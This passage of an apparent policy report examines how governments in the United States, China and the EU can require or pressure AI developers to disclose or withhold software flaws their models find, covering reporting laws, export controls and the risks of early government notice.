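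The result changes if all five laboratories have found the same 2,000 flaws. Thieves could then steal them from any of the five, and one well-guarded database would be safer if the laboratories deleted their copies, which they are unlikely to do while maintainers are still asking them questions. If the flaws are all different, a database of 10,000 would attract more capable thieves than any one laboratory does, so assuming that the database and each laboratory are equally likely to be robbed favours the government.

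The government's record doesn't suggest that it would keep flaws much safer. The NSA and the CIA both lost their tools. After Vault 7, Senator Wyden complained that the law exempts intelligence agencies from the basic security rules that other federal agencies must follow (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*). In June 2026 Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems during an authorised test, although it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, 2026). These failures make it hard to argue that flaws are safer with the government simply because it is the government, though they don't prove that a civilian agency such as CISA, which works under different rules, would lose a database.

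A clearinghouse could do much of its work without holding reports or exploits. Laboratories could keep those and send it only the program's name, the part affected, a severity rating and a contact. The clearinghouse could then spot likely duplicates and put the finders in touch. Even this index would need protection, since Madhavapeddy's agents found a flaw in OCaml from little more than a rough description. But a thief would still have to search for each flaw, and the clearinghouse could delete entries once patches were released.

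## What law and official pressure can require of a developer

A government could order an AI developer to hand over the unpatched flaws its models find, or pressure it to do so, rather than wait for the company to send them to a clearinghouse. American officials have little legal power to give such an order, but they have many ways to apply pressure. China already requires software vendors to report flaws to the state, and since September 2026 the European Union has required vendors to report flaws that attackers are using.

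### American law on reporting and secrecy

No general federal statute requires someone who finds a flaw in another party's software to report it. American reporting laws deal mostly with attacks. A 2022 law, for example, requires CISA to write rules under which operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within 72 hours, but a flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident. A clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars agencies from using the act to demand information from companies or to make contracts conditional on sharing it. The clause doesn't limit powers under other laws, and it would lapse with the rest of the act.

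Officials also have no general power to make a private finder keep a flaw secret. Courts presume that an order blocking publication in advance violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In August 2008, Boston's transit authority obtained a temporary order stopping three MIT students from describing flaws in its fare cards at a conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later because he doubted that the computer crime law it relied on covered giving a talk. The conference had already ended, so the order had prevented the talk despite its weak legal basis.

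Congress has made exceptions for a few subjects. Information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and in 1978 the NSA briefly used it against George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed an encryption device. A developer that finds a software flaw has no reason to patent it, so this law would rarely apply.

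Classification can restrict a developer further, but only when the government is involved. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can classify only what the government owns, controls or produces, or what someone else produces for it. A flaw that Anthropic finds with its own model and money meets none of these conditions. If the NSA pays Anthropic to search a program, the agency can classify the results, and an Anthropic employee who then told the program's maintainer about a flaw could go to prison.

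Suppose an Anthropic engineer working at the NSA learns that the agency is exploiting the flaw in the compression library. A week later, the engineer's colleagues at Anthropic find the same flaw on their own. They are free to report it, but the engineer can't tell them to hurry or wait, because either remark could reveal the operation.

Contracts for unclassified work can also restrict disclosure. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release information about their work under a contract without approval. The clause is meant for press releases but could delay a report to a software maintainer, so a developer that signs it should add an exception for flaws in other people's software.

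### Stretching the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. According to press reports in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to get Anthropic's model on its own terms, but later labelled the company a supply chain risk instead.

Under the act, the government might order a developer to search military software for flaws ahead of its other work. It is much less clear that officials could demand flaws the developer has already found. The act covers services, goods and some related technical information, but the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that it reports flaws to maintainers and doesn't sell them. A company that had already searched for flaws under an NSA contract would have a harder time making that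 argument.

Another section of the act lets the president demand information needed to administer the act. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this section to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could probably use the same section to ask how many unpatched flaws a developer holds in software that weapons makers depend on. A demand for exploits to use in spying, however, would have little to do with defence production. Neither power forbids the developer from also telling the software's maintainer about a flaw. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

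### Surveillance orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government secretly direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more kinds of companies, and it may well cover a developer that stores its users' conversations. The government could therefore obtain a foreign customer's chats, including any flaw the customer had pasted into them.

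The section doesn't apply well to a developer's own research, because the government can demand only help that serves to collect a target's communications. Officials might argue that a flaw in a mail server helps them read the mail, but the developer that found the flaw doesn't carry the mail. A company can challenge a directive in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. That court works largely in secret, so the public might not learn for years whether the government had made this argument.

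Investigators can use a warrant or subpoena to obtain company files that relate to a crime. Courts have disagreed about whether they can force a company to do more than hand over what it has. In February 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, while a judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. The FBI dropped the California case in March after paying for another way into the phone, and no higher court settled the question.

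On a plain reading, these laws allow a developer to tell a maintainer about a flaw it found independently, even if the NSA would prefer that it didn't. The government has more power over AI companies through their contracts and product releases than through these laws.

### Early access to models

Executive Order 14409 directs officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

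These clauses cover models, not the flaws that models find. But an agency that has a model for 30 days can use it to search for flaws, and the order doesn't specify whom the testers must tell about any they find. That decision would normally be made through the VEP.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, which users can't download, and limits which employees can access a model under review. Models would stay in high-security facilities, with detailed logs of who used them. These measures would help protect the models from theft, and the logs could show whether testers had searched real software for flaws, if someone outside the agency were allowed to read them.

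Testing could also lead officials to ask for a company's own findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies taking part in testing may face more probing questions about their red-team results. As OpenAI's benchmark showed, a model tested on real software may find zero-days by accident, so full test results could include flaws that no maintainer knows about. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that trusted partners may also have to consider requests for sensitive information. Both are predictions, and no public account shows officials demanding a list of flaws.

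A rule about findings may come from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In late June *Policy Pulse* reported that the office was working on a separate framework for disclosing sensitive AI-generated findings. *Policy Pulse* also said there was no public answer to the question of where AI-discovered zero-days go.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all of the models. DiMolfetta also relays a New York Times report that the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Defense One quoted Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, as saying it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools. These statements are about the models rather than the flaws a developer finds with them.

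The public now has less information for judging these arrangements. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, raised reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests models, had been ordered to stop publishing its results.

Developers can also find "voluntary" requests hard to refuse. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to. The company called this a short-term step and released the model publicly in July. Officials did not need a statute because the company expected to need their goodwill again. They could likewise ask a developer to delay reporting a flaw.

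### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the work.

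President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The published accounts mention no promise about whom a company will tell when its model finds a flaw. Under the closest clause, companies should make sure their models don't break into systems in unintended ways. That would not stop a company from deliberately giving an exploit to an agency.

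In early December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring their outside auditors and 31 January for having minimum internal standards for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could also ask its auditor to check how long it takes to tell maintainers about confirmed flaws and whether any official has requested a delay, though the accord doesn't require this.

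Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed on the dates. AI companies therefore discuss safety with the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. He could easily use those discussions to ask for early notice of a flaw, though there is no public evidence that he has.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the limits the company had set on military use of Claude. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon also told military contractors not to do business with Anthropic, which threatened far more of the company's income than the loss of its own government contracts did.

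Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Fortune (2026) reported that Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. The government was expected to contest the ruling.

The dispute shows how much a company can lose by refusing, and that it can win in court. It is weak evidence about software flaws, since neither side described a demand for them. The ruling might also be less useful to a company that quietly refused to share a flaw. Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in public, so it could argue that officials were punishing its speech. A company that refused in private and then lost a contract would have more trouble proving why it lost the contract.

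### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June a government order led Anthropic to withdraw a product within days of its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 12 June, requiring a licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

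The government worried that a reported way around the models' safeguards would let users find zero-days and write exploits. Anthropic said the weaknesses involved were minor and common to other models. On 26 June a second letter let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

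Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters are usually secret. The department has often used them to stop chip sales to named Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found this one unprecedented in its breadth.

Lawyers doubted the letter's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress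 was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

No court decided the matter. An American legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued, but dropped the case once access returned. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and no rule required it, according to S&P Global (2026). The VEP, by comparison, lets ten departments and agencies take part in deciding whether to keep a single flaw secret.

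The government didn't ask for Anthropic's findings in this case either. Its method is more worrying for disclosure than its demands, because unpublished technical information can also count as an export. A 2021 regulation currently protects ordinary reports by exempting vulnerability disclosure, including reports to whoever is responsible for fixing the flaw, from its controls on technology for intrusion software. But an official who believes a model's answers are exports might also try to make a developer get a licence before emailing a foreign maintainer about a flaw.

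Export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so such a letter might have the perverse effect of requiring the developer to get permission to warn the maintainer privately but not to publish the flaw. A court might well strike the letter down because it would restrict speech meant to get software repaired, but the case would probably take longer than the two weeks the volunteers need to write a patch.

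### Bills in Congress and the states

Three large proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They deal mainly with testing models and blocking dangerous ones. Their published outlines neither require developers to report flaws that a model finds in other people's software nor bar them from giving those flaws to intelligence agencies first.

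The SAFE AI Act could affect disclosure because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with broad access might see thousands of unpatched flaws. Congress could address this with a one-sentence provision forbidding evaluators to pass on a flaw for any purpose except repair.

State bills have a similar gap. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that all ten bills regulate developers but none protects researchers who use AI to look for flaws. Michigan's bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A cautious developer might respond by blocking customers who look for flaws in order to fix them.

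### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules on software flaws took effect on 1 September 2021. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage other finders to report to the ministry but don't plainly require it. Finders generally can't publish a flaw before the vendor has a patch, and they can't give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor.

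A Chinese researcher may therefore still tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but may not share it with a foreign coordinator or security company. Within months, the distinction between vendors and other finders offered less protection in practice. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Staff at Chinese AI companies who remember this will probably report flaws to the ministry even when the rules don't require it.

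Chinese intelligence officers appear to have access to these reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares its database with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners included an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. This is strong evidence of access, but it doesn't show which flaws the agency used.

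Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and considered the new reporting rules a likely reason. The timing is consistent with that, but the groups could also have become better at finding flaws, or Microsoft better at noticing them. Nobody outside China can match a particular attack to a report made to the ministry.

The rules have not stopped foreigners from publishing flaws in Chinese products. Mosk notes that researchers abroad can do so without the vendor's help, through an independent body that issues CVE identifiers. The share of Chinese flaws published in this way did not change after Project Glasswing began, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them. So vendors have not simply stopped disclosing flaws, though a flaw may have been in a government database for weeks before it was published.

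### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no more than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

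The duty to report a flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it. A successful test by an AI model doesn't count, and the act's preamble says that flaws found through good-faith research should not be subject to compulsory reporting. Most of what AI developers find is therefore exempt. A developer that makes its own apps is the manufacturer of those apps, but using its model to search a compression library's code doesn't make it the manufacturer of that library.

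From December 2027, another part of the act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component it uses, including an open-source one, to report the flaw to whoever maintains that component. If an AI developer builds the compression library into an app it sells in Europe and finds the flaw there, it will have to tell the volunteers.

In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft act. They feared that dozens of government bodies would gain an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also thought vendors might become less willing to hear from researchers if each report could start a 24-hour deadline for notifying governments. They asked for an explicit ban on using the disclosed flaws for intelligence or offensive purposes, and for a deadline that began only once a fix existed.

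Lawmakers met some of these concerns by protecting good-faith research and letting response teams delay passing on a report for security reasons. But they kept the 24-hour deadline and did not add the explicit ban on intelligence use. The experts' fear of misuse is still reasonable, but a flaw attackers are already exploiting is a much less valuable secret than one only its finder knows. Europe's rule is therefore less useful to spies than China's, even if both have weak limits on use.

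Theft of the reported flaws may be the greater danger. In late June, 75 days before the deadline, *Policy Pulse* reported that ENISA's reporting platform was not yet formally operational. If officials finish it in a hurry, it would be an unsafe place to store a list of working attacks.

### One flaw, several governments

Suppose an American laboratory finds two unexploited flaws, one in software from a company in Munich and the other in a router from a company in Shenzhen. The table covers the case where the laboratory has no contract restricting what it may say and no business in China.

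| | Munich | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Must the laboratory tell anyone? | No | No; China's rules are aimed at people and companies inside the country |
| Whom may it tell? | The company, CISA, a European response team | The company, CISA, an independent coordinator |
| What must the company tell its government? | Nothing, unless attackers use the flaw | Details of the flaw, within two days |
| Who probably knows after a week? | The company | The company and the Chinese state |

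If the Shenzhen company is on the American government's export blacklist, as Huawei is, the laboratory should also ask a lawyer before sending unpublished technical details.

Reporting the router flaw to the company that maintains it gives the Chinese state a chance to use it against everyone who owns the router. Keeping quiet would also leave those owners exposed, many of them outside China, and would suit any American agency that wanted to exploit the flaw. The laboratory should still tell the company, because nobody else can write the patch. It can reduce the risk by leaving out the working exploit, setting a short deadline and preparing advice for owners in case the company does nothing.

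A flaw in a shared component calls for a different order of notification. If the Shenzhen company's router contains the compression library, the laboratory can tell the volunteers first and notify the company when the patch comes out, as Microsoft now does with some Chinese security firms. The company's customers would get the fix later than others and be exposed for longer, but early notice would give the Chinese state two weeks' knowledge of a flaw that also affects phones and hospitals everywhere.

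Even under this plan, if one of the two volunteers lives in Chengdu, that volunteer may have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days, because China's rules don't make clear whether an unpaid maintainer counts as a vendor. The laboratory could write only to the other volunteer, in Germany, but it would then be treating the one in Chengdu as a suspect because of where they live. It would do better to ask the project in advance who should receive private reports, and let the maintainers decide how to handle the risk.

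These conflicts would become much worse if every government demanded to hear first. Only one can, so a laboratory with offices in three countries would have to break the law in at least two of them. If ten governments instead took turns, with two days each before the volunteer maintainers were told, work on a patch would start 20 days late. If all ten heard at once, and each had an independent 5% chance of leaking or using the flaw before the patch, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%, rising to about 79% with 30 governments.

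Each government may still be tempted to demand early notice of the flaws its own laboratories find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rival states each gain two points from such notice and lose three when the rival gets the same privilege. If neither demands it, both score zero. If only one demands it, that state scores two, so each has a reason to go ahead, but if both do, each scores minus one. A state with far more computers to protect might lose more than three.

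China already requires its vendors to report software flaws to the government. An American law giving the NSA first notice would not stop those reports, and other governments could cite it as a precedent for demanding the same from American companies' foreign offices. If developers everywhere told maintainers first and quickly, early notice would be less useful to any government because maintainers would soon patch the flaw.
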